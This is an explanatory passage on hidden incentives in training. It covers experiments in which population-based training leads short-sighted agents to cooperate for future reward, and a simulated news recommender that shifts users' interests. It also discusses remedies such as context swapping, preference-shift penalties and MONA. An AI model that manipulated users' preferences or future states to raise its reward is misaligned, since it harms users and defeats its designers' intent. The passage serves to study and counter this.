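The opposite problem arises when a designer wants an agent to ignore its effect on others' later behaviour. A news recommender, for example, can improve its predictions by learning what users like or by making their tastes more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners meant to optimize only immediate results still act to improve later ones.

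Their reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it should defect and ignore the later gain. Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient defect and pass the test.

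Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning rates. It trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, even though their own learning algorithm and rewards had not changed. Frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

This happened even when replacement followed every step and depended only on the latest reward. An agent that cooperates with a steady probability c has an average reward of

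$$c-\tfrac12c-\tfrac12=\tfrac12(c-1)$$

The first term is the benefit of having probably cooperated last time. The policy gradient treats the last action as given, so it leaves out this benefit, includes only the penalty of ½, and lowers c. Selection compares whole agents and favors those with a higher c, which earn more on average because they probably also cooperated the time before.

An outer loop that adds up rewards over several steps can also teach agents to cooperate, because it covers a longer period than the agents' own objective. Q-learning can fail the test even without an outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, three of five Q-learners kept cooperating 80–90% of the time because their current and previous actions were correlated.

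As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates agents through copies of the environment so that the next agent benefits from a cooperative action. In most cases, this brought cooperation close to the level without selection, though small populations with frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increases users' interest in similar ones and makes dissatisfied users less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Because the simulation assumes that recommendations change users, we cannot use it to estimate how large the effect is in practice, but it does show that the choice of training procedure can strengthen the effect.

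A designer should therefore test the whole training process, including any automatic tuning and the selection of the best agents, in a game where agents must give up immediate reward to influence the future. If agents do this only when selection is switched on, selection is the source of the unintended incentive.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) later tried to measure and limit the influence directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on past user data to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. A designer can then penalise the recommender for changes outside a range considered safe, such as changes that would not have happened without it. The method worked in simulations, but it needs a good model of how preferences change, and someone must decide which changes are acceptable.

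*MONA* (2025) instead limits what each action gets credit for by training agents on immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the current action. The paper proves that such an agent, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof concerns the agent's own objective, so it would not rule out the incentive Krueger and colleagues found, which came from selecting among agents that were already short-sighted.
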